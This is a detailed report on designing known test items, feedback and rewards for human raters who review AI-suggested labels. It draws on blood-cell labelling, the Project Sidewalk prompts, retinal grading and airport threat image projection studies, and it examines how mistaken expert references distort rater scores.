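Raters would also need to update their item-specific distrust whenever the model changes. Suppose a new version were right on 98% of insults as well. In 200 posts, a rater who still relied on their own reading and was right 80% of the time would get 40 labels wrong, while a rater who accepted every suggestion would get four wrong.

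## Choosing the known items, the timing and the form of feedback

Known items drawn at random from an ordinary queue will mostly show raters that the model was right. An organisation can choose a different mix of known items, but that mix may also affect how raters judge the rest of the queue.

### What rarity does to judgement

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in radiology and baggage screening. When few items are positive, people say "no" more readily, so they miss more positives but raise fewer false alarms. The opposite happens when most items are positive.

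In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from students who had sorted images of white blood cells into blasts (cancerous cells) and non-blasts. The students knew what share of the images showed blasts and got no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts.

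Asking more people doesn't necessarily help, because rarity pushes them all in the same direction. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. In the 10% condition, a majority vote of seven students missed more blasts than the average student alone. Reviewers of AI labels could have the same problem. Beck's participants caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule in the instructions. If three such people reviewed each figure and the majority decided, they would catch about 23%.

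### A field experiment with two mixes of known items

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prize money by labelling medical images. A third of the images were known items, mixed at random with unlabelled ones. Participants learned the right answer immediately after each known item and got no feedback on the rest. The experiment tested the choice of known items but not reliance on a model, because participants saw no AI suggestions.

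The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups, which differed in two ways. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the known items, and participants either gave a yes-or-no answer or used a slider to give the probability that the image showed a blast. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every group. In total, 290 people took part, with 67 to 75 in each group. The analysis left out anyone who had judged fewer than 200 images.

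Participants for whom half the known items were blasts missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered. This looks like a lower threshold for saying "blast" rather than greater skill at recognising blasts.

The feedback may not be the only cause. Participants in the 50% groups also saw more blasts, about 30% of all images compared with 20% in the other groups. And because prizes depended only on the known items, saying "blast" more often was a sensible way to win. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

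The change is also not always worthwhile. Among 1,000 unlabelled images, 200 of which show blasts, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point catches two more blasts, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point adds eight false alarms. Total errors therefore rise unless the miss rate falls by at least four times as many points as the false-alarm rate rises. Epping and colleagues recommend balanced feedback especially where misses do the most harm.

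### Correcting the labels afterwards

An organisation that collects probabilities can also correct the labels later without changing how anyone judges. Epping and colleagues replaced each probability p with a recalibrated value f(p):

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The known items provide the data to estimate α and β. With the invented values α = 2 and β = 2.25, a probability of 36% becomes 75%, while 10% stays at about 10%. A correction like this helps when people are too cautious about likely blasts but right about clear non-blasts.

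The researchers first recalibrated each participant's answers separately. They then averaged nine answers per image to make a crowd label, and in one version they recalibrated the crowd labels as well. The table shows the results for the groups whose known items contained 20% blasts.

| Type of label | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
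| Individual probabilities, recalibrated | About 60% | About 3% |
| Crowd label from yes/no answers | 28% | Below 3% |
| Crowd label from recalibrated individual probabilities | About 55% | Below 3% |
| The same crowd label, recalibrated again | About 9% | About 3% |

Recalibrating each person's answers separately made the misses worse. Someone who judged 200 images had seen only about 67 known items, including about 13 blasts, which is little data for estimating two numbers. Epping and colleagues think corrections based on so few items can be unstable and excessive. Pooling everyone's answers gave a much better correction. Even without recalibration, crowd labels from probabilities missed far fewer blasts than those from yes/no answers, because averaging probabilities keeps information about how unsure people were.

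Image classifiers trained on these labels had strengths and weaknesses similar to those of the labels. The classifier trained on the yes/no crowd labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. Among the 20% groups, the twice-recalibrated labels again led to the fewest misses. But the classifiers' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels.

### Adding more of the model's mistakes

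A similar choice arises when people review AI-generated labels. Nobody in Epping's experiment did this, so what follows is an inference. The rare event in review is a wrong suggestion. If the prevalence effect works the same way here, raters who seldom see wrong suggestions will accept too many of them. Adding items that the model got wrong to the feedback would give raters practice in catching errors, but could also make the model seem less accurate than it is.

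The second effect could do a lot of damage. Suppose a model is right on 90% of items in a two-label queue, and a rater's discrimination (d′) is 1.5. The rater adopts the threshold that would produce the fewest errors on the feedback items, then applies it to the ordinary queue. The table shows the outcome for 1,000 ordinary items.

| Wrong suggestions among feedback items | Model errors caught | Right labels spoiled | Wrong labels left |
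|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 12 | 88 |
| 25% | 51 | 62 | 111 |
| 50% | 77 | 204 | 227 |

Without review, 100 labels would be wrong. A rater who fully adapted to the 50% mix would catch most of the model's errors but leave more than 200 labels wrong. The 50% mix would be better than the 10% mix only if missing an error did at least about 3.6 times as much harm as spoiling a correct label.

Real raters would probably adapt only partly. The table also leaves out the reason for adding errors, which is to help raters recognise them. If practice raised the rater's d′ to 2.0 and they kept a threshold that suited the ordinary queue, they would catch 46 errors, spoil 16 correct labels and leave only 70 labels wrong.

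The organisation therefore wants raters to learn from the extra mistakes without concluding that the model is usually wrong. It could tell them that it chose these items because the model had failed on them, and tell them how often the model fails in the ordinary queue. Whether this would be enough is unknown. The students in the reanalysed data adjusted to how common blasts were, but they had heard the figure and also seen the images, so their results don't show what hearing the figure alone would have done.

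The added mistakes should also involve more than one label, so that raters don't just become wary of "hate speech". In a related experiment, von Felten and colleagues found that people were worse at judging when to rely on an AI tool trained on data with too many dengue cases than on one trained on balanced data. The researchers had expected this, because right and wrong advice may be harder to tell apart when the tool keeps naming the same disease. But the imbalance in their experiment changed the AI's advice, whereas an imbalance in the added mistakes would only change which mistakes raters see.

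Epping and colleagues suggest keeping two sets of known items. One is for measuring performance and has the same share of positives as the real work. The other is for giving feedback, with a mix chosen to counteract bias. For AI review, the first set would contain model errors at their usual rate, and raters would not be told the answers to it.

### How many known items to use

DiagnosUs used the same share of known items in every group, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller share would have worked as well. A third is a large share to use, because judgements of known items produce no new labels.

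A smaller share also changes the overall mix less. Suppose a rater reviews 4,000 posts a month, and 120 of them are known items, including 40 model-error items. If the model is wrong on 10% of the other 3,880 posts, the rater sees 428 wrong suggestions, or 10.7% of all posts. This is close to the 10% the rater would see without the known items, so any change in the rater's threshold would have to come mainly from the feedback. However, the rater gets feedback on only about six posts per working day, so it may take weeks to learn about a particular kind of error.

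### When to reveal the answer

DiagnosUs showed participants the answer to each known item immediately, while they could still remember why they had chosen theirs. In AI review, immediate feedback may lead raters who have just seen the model fail to reject the next few suggestions too readily. Raters who get the answers in a batch can see whether several mistakes have something in common, but they may have forgotten their reasoning. Epping and colleagues did not compare different timings.

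Once an organisation has revealed an item's answer to a rater, it can't use that item to test them again, which is another reason to keep a separate set of items for measurement.

A system can also intervene before a decision is final. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Project Sidewalk, a website where volunteers mark kerb ramps, obstacles and other features in street images to record how accessible pavements are. Whenever someone placed a label, a small model estimated whether it was wrong. The model used clues such as whether the person had zoomed in or added optional details and how far the label was from a junction, but did not analyse the image itself.

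If the model classified a label as probably wrong, the person saw a prompt to confirm it and a tip, such as not to mark driveways as kerb ramps. The person could keep the label, remove it or look at common mistakes. The researchers needed few expert labels because they trained the model mostly on labels that simple rules had marked as probably right or wrong, then adjusted it with 200 expert-checked labels from each city.

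In an experiment with 34 people, half received these prompts. Li and colleagues then checked every label. With prompts, 1,318 of 1,483 labels were right (89%), compared with 1,347 of 2,091 without them (64%).

Wrong kerb-ramp labels account for 80% of the difference in wrong labels between the groups. People placed 487 of them without prompts and 23 with prompts. Of all other labels combined, 86% were right with prompts and 78% without.

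The system issued only 172 prompts, some of them mistaken, so it can't have prevented 579 wrong labels one at a time. People may have learned from an early prompt that driveways don't count and stopped marking them, as one participant described doing. The group without prompts may also have happened to include a few people who marked a lot of driveways. Both groups improved equally on a quiz about the labels, which is some evidence against the first explanation, but the quiz had only four images per label type.

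The prompts were right 88% of the time for kerb ramps, but only 36% for obstacles and 38% for damaged surfaces, so most prompts about obstacles and damaged surfaces questioned a correct label. People given prompts took 22% longer on average. This difference was not statistically significant, but times varied so much that the prompts may still have slowed people down.

No AI suggested labels in this experiment, and the prompts came from a model's estimate rather than a reference decision. Such warnings could backfire in AI review if the model that suggested the label also triggered them, because they would mostly appear when the rater disagreed with the model. Raters would then be warned for rejecting a wrong suggestion but not for accepting one. The warnings should therefore rely on separate evidence, such as a rater accepting a label before scrolling to the end of the post.

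### A verdict or the reasons behind it

With the simplest feedback, raters learn only whether they matched the experts. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people learn more if they also see the experts' reasoning. Ten eye care professionals looked for four conditions in photographs of the retina, without seeing AI suggestions.

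Three retina specialists had set the reference decisions. They first labelled the images separately, and where they disagreed, they took turns explaining their reasoning in writing and revising their answers. The researchers selected images that had caused such disagreements, so the cases were difficult.

The ten graders labelled 36 images and then received a document comparing their answers with the specialists'. One group saw only the answers, while the other also saw the specialists' discussions. Both groups reviewed the cases they had got wrong and then labelled 36 new images. Each new image matched an earlier one that the specialists had disagreed about for the same reason.

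The discussions helped graders understand their mistakes. Graders who saw the discussions strongly agreed that they understood the reasons for the right answer in 49% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 17.5% for graders who saw only the answers. They also more often planned to change how they graded (55% against 41%). Some graders in the answers-only group had to guess which detail in the image had determined the right answer.

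There is less evidence that the discussions improved decisions. For one condition, a blocked retinal artery, accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points among graders who saw discussions and by 1.7 points among the others. For the other three conditions, Schaekermann and colleagues found no difference between the groups. If discussions had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one test would still be significant about 19% of the time. The study had only ten graders and did not measure whether any improvement lasted.

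The reasons have to be specific to be useful. Graders gave mixed ratings to a discussion full of vague and uncertain language and to one with only a single comment. In the football example, a rater who saw only the answer would have to work out the rule about protected groups.

Graders who saw discussions also became less confident and found similar cases harder afterwards. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest that graders can easily see how difficult a case was from a discussion between specialists, but not from a verdict alone. In AI review, a rater who realises that a case is hard might read it more carefully or decide that the model is probably right.

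### Scores, comparisons and rewards

Feedback can make people perform worse. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 comparisons of people with and without feedback on many kinds of task. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, which would put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of people without it. But performance fell in more than a third of the comparisons, and chance variation between samples could not explain this. Whether the feedback was positive or negative made no consistent difference.

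Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), explain these mixed results by whether feedback directs people's attention to the task or to themselves. When people think about themselves, they have less attention left for the work, and their feelings about the feedback may interfere with it. Feedback had weaker effects when it included praise or destructive criticism.

Comparing raters with their colleagues carries a similar risk, because it encourages them to think about their rank instead of how to improve. For example, telling a rater that they are 41st out of 60 can worry them without showing them what to change.

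Feedback also worked better on simple or familiar tasks. Kluger and DeNisi point out that the people who need feedback most may therefore benefit least from it. A new rater with a complicated rulebook would be an example. They recommend combining feedback with clear goals, which keep attention on the task, and testing whether it works. Their account deals with motivation rather than learning, and the studies long predate AI-generated labels. Still, their findings give an organisation good reason to try a new feedback message on some of its raters first.

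DiagnosUs ranked its participants on a leaderboard. First place won $30, and places eight to twelve won $1 each. Every group had the same prizes, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the ranking had. Beck's bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect.

Epping and colleagues scored probability answers with a quadratic rule, which rewards honesty. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a blast counts as 1 and a non-blast as 0. Someone who thinks an image has a 30% chance of showing a blast can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say 30%, 0.25 if they say 50% and 0.30 if they say 0%. Prizes for the top few places weaken the incentive to answer honestly, since a participant who needs an exceptional score to win may gamble on extreme answers.

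Rewards for reviewing AI labels should not pay people for accepting everything. One option is to reward the number of wrong labels a rater corrects minus the number of right labels they spoil, scaled to the mix of right and wrong labels in the ordinary queue. Someone who accepts every label then earns nothing. If the model is right 90% of the time, a rater who keeps 97% of right labels and corrects 60% of wrong ones would score +33 per 1,000 items. A rater who keeps 88% and corrects 70% would score −38, and could raise that to zero by accepting every suggestion.

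If the organisation considers a missed error three times as bad as a spoiled label, it should count each correction three times. The two raters then score +153 and +102, and both have a reason to keep checking.

### A sample message for one rater

Here is how a platform might report a month's results to one of its raters. The figures are invented.

> In September, you reviewed 120 posts that our experts had already labelled. We included extra posts that the model got wrong, so it was wrong on one in three of these, compared with about one in ten in your normal queue. When the model was wrong, you corrected it on 22 of 40 posts (55%). This is a small sample, so your usual rate could be between about 40% and 69%. When the model was right, you kept its label on 76 of 80 posts (95%), and your usual rate is probably between 88% and 98%. You accepted 18 wrong labels. In 12 of these cases, the model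 had suggested "hate speech" for an insult against a group that our rules don't protect. One was a post swearing at a rival football club's fans, who are not a protected group, so the right label was "not hate speech". In October, it would help to check who the target is before you accept or reject "hate speech", because the same insult can be hate speech if it attacks people for their religion or ethnicity.

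The two percentages are this rater's w and c, which can't be recovered from a single agreement rate of 82%. The last sentence of the message warns the rater against simply rejecting "hate speech" more often. The message doesn't mention colleagues, and its goal is about the next post rather than the rater's score. None of the experiments above tested a message like this one.

These figures imply that 91% of the labels in the ordinary queue would be right after this rater's review, compared with 90% for the model alone. But the margin of error is almost 5 points, so the rater could be improving the labels or making them worse. Even if the rater corrects 28 of 40 model errors in October, the rise could be luck, so the next message shouldn't congratulate them on it.

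## Test items in live inspection work

Airports have mixed test items into live work for at least two decades. Guns and bombs almost never turn up in real baggage, so screeners (the raters in this setting) could work for years without finding out whether they would notice one. In a method called threat image projection, many airports therefore insert images of threats into X-rays of passengers' bags and tell screeners right away whether they caught them. The basic system tests whether screeners can find a threat themselves, with no AI suggestion to accept or reject.

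### How an airport inserts a threat

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how threat image projection works at a cabin-baggage checkpoint. The software picks a pre-recorded image of a threat at random and places it somewhere in the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener has a limited time to raise an alarm. The next step depends on the bag and the screener's decision.

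| What the image contains | Screener raises an alarm | Screener clears the bag |
|---|---|---|
| An inserted threat | Message reports a hit | Message reports a miss |
| Nothing inserted, harmless bag | Message reports that nothing was inserted | No message |
| Nothing inserted, real threat | The same message, although the screener was right | No message |

The feedback is therefore certain only for inserted threats. If a screener spots a real knife, the system records the alarm the same way as a false alarm. If they miss it, they get no message, just as when they correctly clear a harmless bag.

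The software can test hold baggage screeners more completely than cabin screeners. Hold baggage screeners often work away from the passengers, so the software can show them whole pre-recorded bags, including harmless ones, and measure how often they raise false alarms. Cabin screeners would notice that the image didn't match the real bag in front of them.

Airports use the records to decide which screeners need more training. The US Transportation Security Administration used the daily tests to evaluate individual officers and shape its training, according to its page *Threat Image Projection*, archived in 2009. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners who score below a minimum for remedial training, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). These screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

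### How much data an individual score needs

A screener's score is usually their hit rate, the share of inserted threats they detect. The closest equivalent in label review is the share of wrong suggestions a rater catches. Hofer and Schwaninger examined how many months of results an airport must pool before hit rates reliably distinguish one screener from another.

They calculated each screener's hit rate separately for even and odd days and correlated the two across screeners. A correlation near 1 means that screeners who did better on even days also did better on odd days, while one near 0 means that the differences between screeners were mostly noise.

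| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Ratio of test images to bags | 1 to 50 | 1 to 30 |
| Correlation with one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with all the data | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |

Comparing consecutive periods instead of even and odd days gave correlations of up to 0.58 for cabin baggage, which is still too low to assess individuals. For hold baggage, pooling three months of data raised the even-odd correlation above 0.8, and six months raised it above 0.9.

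A lack of data was not the only problem with the cabin scores. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how a reliability of r changes when people complete k times as many similar tests:

reliability with k times the tests = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Seven times as much data should have raised reliability from 0.19 to about 0.62, but it only reached 0.33. Hofer and Schwaninger suspect that the cabin baggage tests were too easy. Nearly everyone had a high hit rate, so screeners' scores differed little. The software also placed threats at random, so one person might get a gun in plain view and another the same gun behind a laptop. In the hold baggage system, each bomb always appeared in the same position in a given bag.

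An easy test can estimate each person's hit rate precisely and still rank people badly. If 100 inserted threats are so easy that screeners' true hit rates average 95%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, chance adds an error of about 2 points to each score and reliability is about 0.66. With harder threats, an average of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the error doubles to about 4 points, but reliability rises to about 0.85. The better test depends on whether the organisation wants to know how many threats its staff catch or which staff need training.

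Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, analysed 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 cabin baggage screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 92 threats per screener in the first half-year and 205 in the eighth, probably because screeners' hit rates had risen and their scores had become more alike. Buser suggests replacing part of the image library regularly, for example 10% a year, so that screeners don't memorise the images.

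She considers 0.7 adequate for a first indication but recommends at least 0.8 when a score has consequences, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 would take about 158 threats in the first half-year and 351 in the eighth, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The average screener saw 345 per half-year, so even daily testing would have fallen just short of 0.8 in the eighth half-year.

A rater who sees 40 model-error items a month, as in the sample message, would need about two to five months to see 92 to 205 of them. This assumes that raters differ about as much as screeners do. Even if the ranking were reliable, the organisation would still have to report the uncertainty of each rater's percentage.

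### What a high hit rate leaves out

Screeners can also increase their hit rate by raising the alarm more often. In the cabin study, individual screeners raised the alarm on between 0% and 19% of bags without an inserted threat. Some of these alarms may have been justified, but Hofer and Schwaninger attribute the variation to differences in how readily people raise the alarm.

Take two screeners. One detects 72% of inserted threats and raises an alarm on 2% of harmless bags. The other detects 85% and raises an alarm on 10%. If the airport's minimum were 80%, only the first would have to retrain. The d′ formula used earlier for label review favours that screener instead, with 2.64 against 2.32. Neither comparison is right if harmless bags vary less in how suspicious they look than bags with threats do. Buser's laboratory experiment supports a measure that allows for this difference:

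d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of apparent suspiciousness among harmless bags divided by the spread among bags with threats. With s = 0.6, the value Buser found suitable for X-ray images, both screeners score about 2.2. They are equally good at telling threats from harmless items, but one is quicker to raise an alarm. The right value for label review may be different, but the example is a reason for caution in interpreting a change in d′ when raters' readiness to reject suggestions also shifts a lot.

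Buser also checked whether the scores predict detection outside the system. The airport ran 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners detected 79.5% of them, and those with higher scores on inserted threats were more likely to do so. This is good evidence that performance on inserted threats is relevant to detecting real ones. But both measures count only detections, so part of the relationship could come from some screeners raising more alarms in both situations.

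Screeners also detected inserted threats more often than real items in covert tests, so their scores on inserted threats overstated how well they would do against smugglers.

### Whether screeners can recognise the tests

One possible reason is that some inserted threats look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which screeners recognised some of them as tests. This could be harmful if screeners learned to look for signs of a test instead of signs of a threat.

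To find out how common the problem is, Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from one airport. The screeners found flaws in how the software had inserted the threat in 24% of the images. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle beside neatly aligned belongings. In 26%, the scenario itself was implausible, such as a gun lying on a small purse where anyone would see it. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems. These problems were much more common when the threat was among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

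These raters had an hour's introduction to the possible flaws and knew that every image contained an inserted threat. Screeners at work might miss these flaws or notice them only after finding the threat. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) therefore tested whether the flaws make threats easier to find. They gave 83 other screeners 600 images each, a quarter of which contained an inserted threat.

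Threats that seemed to pass through another object were no easier to detect. The researchers think people notice this flaw only once they have picked out the threat as a separate object. Misaligned threats were easier to detect, perhaps because an odd angle attracts attention early in the search. In the researchers' statistical model, misalignment lowered the miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points. Only about one image in six was misaligned, so without misalignment the airport's overall miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

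Simple bags had a larger effect. The detection rate was about 10 points lower when the researchers left out images of bags with little in them. The airport's scores may therefore be too high mainly because many tests are easy, and much less because they look fake. These estimates come from associations between image features and detection, since nobody randomly assigned threats to be aligned or misaligned.

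Recognisable tests could cause more problems in a labelling queue. A test post might stand out because it refers to last year's news or because the rater has seen it before. If the organisation has used mostly model-error items, a rater who recognises one has reason to reject the suggestion, much as a cabin screener who recognises a test knows there is a threat. With a representative mix, the rater can't infer the answer from recognising a test, but may read that post more carefully than the others. Their score would then overstate how carefully they read the ordinary queue.

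### Feedback or more frequent threats

Threat image projection gives screeners feedback and makes threats more common, and either could improve detection. Laboratory research provides strong evidence that the frequency of threats affects detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of threats people missed was four times as high when threats appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%.

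Much of this is the change in threshold that Epping and colleagues found with blood cells. But people also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look directly at fewer objects in each image, and *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that they give up sooner when they don't find a target. In some cases, they may press the "nothing here" button too quickly out of habit. A rater who has accepted 30 suggestions in a row could develop the same habit.

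Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that new screeners miss rare targets too, despite their professional training. The screeners first completed three blocks of images with rare threats and no feedback. In the next block, half the images contained threats and the screeners received full feedback. Threats were rare again in the final block. Because frequency and feedback changed together, a difference between blocks could be due to either or both.

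An earlier set of laboratory experiments has the same limitation. Wolfe's team tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection rose only when the team added short bursts of frequent targets with feedback to blocks of rare targets without feedback. False alarms also rose, so people may have become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one.

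Other experiments come closer to separating the effects of target frequency and feedback. The students in Epping's blood-cell data got no feedback in the main part of the experiment, yet they missed more than half of the cancerous cells when these were rare. Haddara and Rahnev compared people with and without feedback on the same letter task and found that feedback did not improve discrimination. These results suggest that frequency can affect misses without feedback and that feedback does not automatically improve detection. Neither experiment involved baggage or experienced inspectors, who might learn from feedback what an unfamiliar threat looks like.

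The argument for feedback in airport screening is based more on motivation. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research showing that feedback motivates people at work and that this motivation can improve cognitive performance. They infer that threat image projection could improve detection in the same way, but their own studies did not compare screeners with and without feedback.

It is also unclear how much the added frequency helps. Airports insert threats into roughly 1% to 4% of images, according to Buser. Laboratory researchers would still call that rare, and they usually compare rare targets with a 50% rate, which reveals little about the effect of going from almost zero to 2%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted targets, which it calls catch trials, in a breast-screening task and found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. The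 comparison was with a second check rather than no help at all, so the result doesn't show that inserted targets are useless. But an organisation with a limited budget should compare using known items with paying for more reviewers.

An airport could separate the two effects by inserting threats at the same rate for all screeners and turning off the messages for a random half of them. Comparing the two halves on both covert tests and false alarms would then show whether the messages had helped.

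### From finding threats to checking a model

None of this evidence shows how screeners respond to automated advice. Label review would be closer to screening with a machine that marks suspected threats before the screener decides. Suppose the machine marked 90% of inserted threats and a screener raised an alarm only when they saw a mark. Their hit rate would be 90%, above the 88% at Riz à Porta's airport, even though they had found no threats themselves. To detect this, the airport would have to report results separately for inserted threats that the machine missed.

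Feedback on those threats might teach screeners to keep searching when the machine marks nothing. In the spacecraft simulation by Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced missed alarms in training were much better at noticing the first missed alarm in the test, but they did not check wrong diagnoses more carefully. So screeners would probably need separate practice with harmless objects that the machine marks as threats.

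Workload could also affect how much screeners rely on such a machine. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, screeners worked for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual maximum of 20 minutes. Their hit rate fell over a session only when they had many images to check per minute. They also rejected fewer bags and decided faster as the session went on. Buser interprets this as a way of saving effort, and compares it with studies in which people relied more on automation when they were busy. A labelling platform could likewise use known items to check whether raters catch fewer model errors late in a shift or when the queue is long.

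Cabin tests are also scored differently from most labelling tests. A screener who clears every bag has a hit rate of zero, but a rater who accepts every suggestion can still get a high agreement rate. A labelling test made up only of model errors would reveal that rater's mistakes. However, someone who rejected every suggestion would do well on it, just as a cabin screener could get a perfect hit rate by raising an alarm on every bag. A labelling test therefore needs correct suggestions too, like the harmless bags in the hold system.

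An organisation could copy the insertion method by taking posts with well-established labels and replacing the AI suggestions with wrong ones. This would provide as many model-error items as it needed, without waiting for the model to make mistakes. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Beck's participants caught most of the spelling mistakes but fewer than a third of the broken rules. If a platform planted spelling mistakes but its model mostly broke rules, the test results would greatly overstate how well reviewers catch the model's errors.

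Feedback on planted errors is also less certain than feedback on inserted threats. When a screener is told that they missed a gun, nobody can dispute that the gun was there, because the software inserted it. But a label planted as an error on a post is wrong only if the experts judged the post correctly, so a rater who is told that they accepted a wrong label has less reason to be sure of it.

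## When the expert decisions may be mistaken

Experts sometimes misread a post or misapply a rule. If that happens on a known item, a rater who judged the post correctly gets a message that they were wrong. The football post has a right answer even if an expert misses it, because the platform's rules determine the answer. Some posts may have no single right answer, which raises different problems. When there is a right answer, the damage depends on how often experts miss it and whether they miss it on the same posts as the model.

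### Smaller differences between raters

Take a task with two labels. A rater is right on a share a of the items, and the reference decisions are right on a share r. If the rater's errors are unrelated to the experts', the rater matches the reference when both are right and also when both are wrong, since only one wrong label exists:

expected agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

A perfect rater therefore has an agreement rate of r, not 100%. The difference between two raters' agreement rates equals the difference in their accuracy multiplied by 2r − 1. At r = 0.70 this factor is 0.40, so a 10-point gap in accuracy becomes a 4-point gap in agreement.

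| Accuracy of the reference (r) | Agreement of a rater who is right 90% of the time | Agreement of a rater who is right 80% of the time | Gap | Known items per rater needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 10 points | About 200 |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 9 points | About 290 |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 8 points | About 420 |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 6 points | About 890 |
| 70% | 66% | 62% | 4 points | About 2,250 |

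The last column gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two raters if they judge different items. References that are right 70% of the time require more than 11 times as many items as references that are always right.

An organisation that knows r can correct for the shrinkage. If A is the agreement rate, the rater's accuracy is (A + r − 1) / (2r − 1), so a rater who matches 66% of references at r = 0.70 is correct about 90% of the time. But dividing by 0.40 makes the margin of error two and a half times as wide, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of items needed.

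### Corrections that are wrong

Individual messages can mislead even if the organisation has adjusted the totals. The experts contradict a rater who is right on a share a(1 − r) of the items, and a rater who is wrong on a share (1 − a)r. The share of corrections that are false is therefore

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r]

For a rater with a = 0.80 and experts with r = 0.95, the share of corrections that are false is 0.04 / 0.23, or 17%. This share rises to 32% for a rater who is right 90% of the time, so better raters get fewer corrections but have less reason to believe each one. When a rater is as accurate as the experts, half of the corrections are false, however accurate they both are.

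The same formula applies to the model. If the model is right on 90% of items and the references on 95%, the model is right on 32% of the items where the two differ. An organisation would list all the items where they differ as model-error items. A rater who never made a mistake would accept the AI's suggestion on nearly a third of them and appear to over-rely on it. If the model were right 98% of the time, 72% of the apparent model errors would be expert errors. The experts should therefore recheck these items before the organisation uses them for feedback, especially if it deliberately adds more of them to the queue.

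The effect of false corrections on raters probably depends on whether the corrections follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes contradict each other and mainly make the feedback less credible. But if the experts consistently misapply a rule, raters can learn the wrong rule from them, which would raise their agreement rate while making their labels worse.

### When the experts saw the same suggestions

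The formulas above assume that experts and models err independently. This assumption fails if the organisation saves expert time by having experts review the model's labels instead of labelling from scratch.

Suppose the model is right on 85% of posts, and the experts accept half of its errors but make no other mistakes. The table compares these experts, on 1,000 posts, with a rater who is always right and a rater who accepts every suggestion.

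| Posts | Model | Experts | Perfect rater | Rubber-stamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | Right | Right | Matches the experts | Matches the experts |
| 75 | Wrong | Right | Matches the experts | Differs |
| 75 | Wrong | Wrong | Differs | Matches the experts |

Both raters match the experts on 925 posts, an agreement rate of 92.5%, and each gets 75 corrections. The rubber-stamper's corrections are all true, but the perfect rater's are all false because the experts accepted a wrong suggestion in each case.

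Reporting results separately for right and wrong suggestions would distinguish these two raters. The perfect rater would correct all 75 of the model errors the experts had noticed, and the rubber-stamper would correct none. But the perfect rater would also seem to have spoiled 75 right labels. A reward for corrections minus spoiled labels would therefore pay both raters nothing.

If the experts accept more than half of the model's errors, the rubber-stamper scores higher than the perfect rater. If they accept 70%, the rubber-stamper would score 95.5% and the perfect rater 89.5%. Beck's participants, who were crowdworkers, accepted 69% of the figures that broke a rule. Experts should know the rules better, but experts in a hurry might not do much better on the errors that are hardest to see.

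Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's apparent performance rose on average when they scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For some themes, its F1 rose by as much as 0.56. Those people were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, so an organisation can't use this figure to predict how far its own experts' labels would shift towards a model's suggestions.

Experts can also make the same errors as a model whose suggestions they have never seen, because models often learn from expert labels. If the experts who labelled the training data missed a certain kind of hate speech, the model may miss it too.

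### How often experts are wrong

Researchers can count expert errors only by comparing the experts' decisions with a better reference, which usually comes from more experts. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs for eye damage from diabetes on a five-step scale. They then discussed every image on which they had differed until they agreed, and the researchers treated this consensus as the right answer.

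By consensus, 210 images showed moderate or worse damage. Working alone, the specialists had caught 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of these. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, so 25 cases were found only through discussion. Each specialist had correctly cleared about 99% of the other images.

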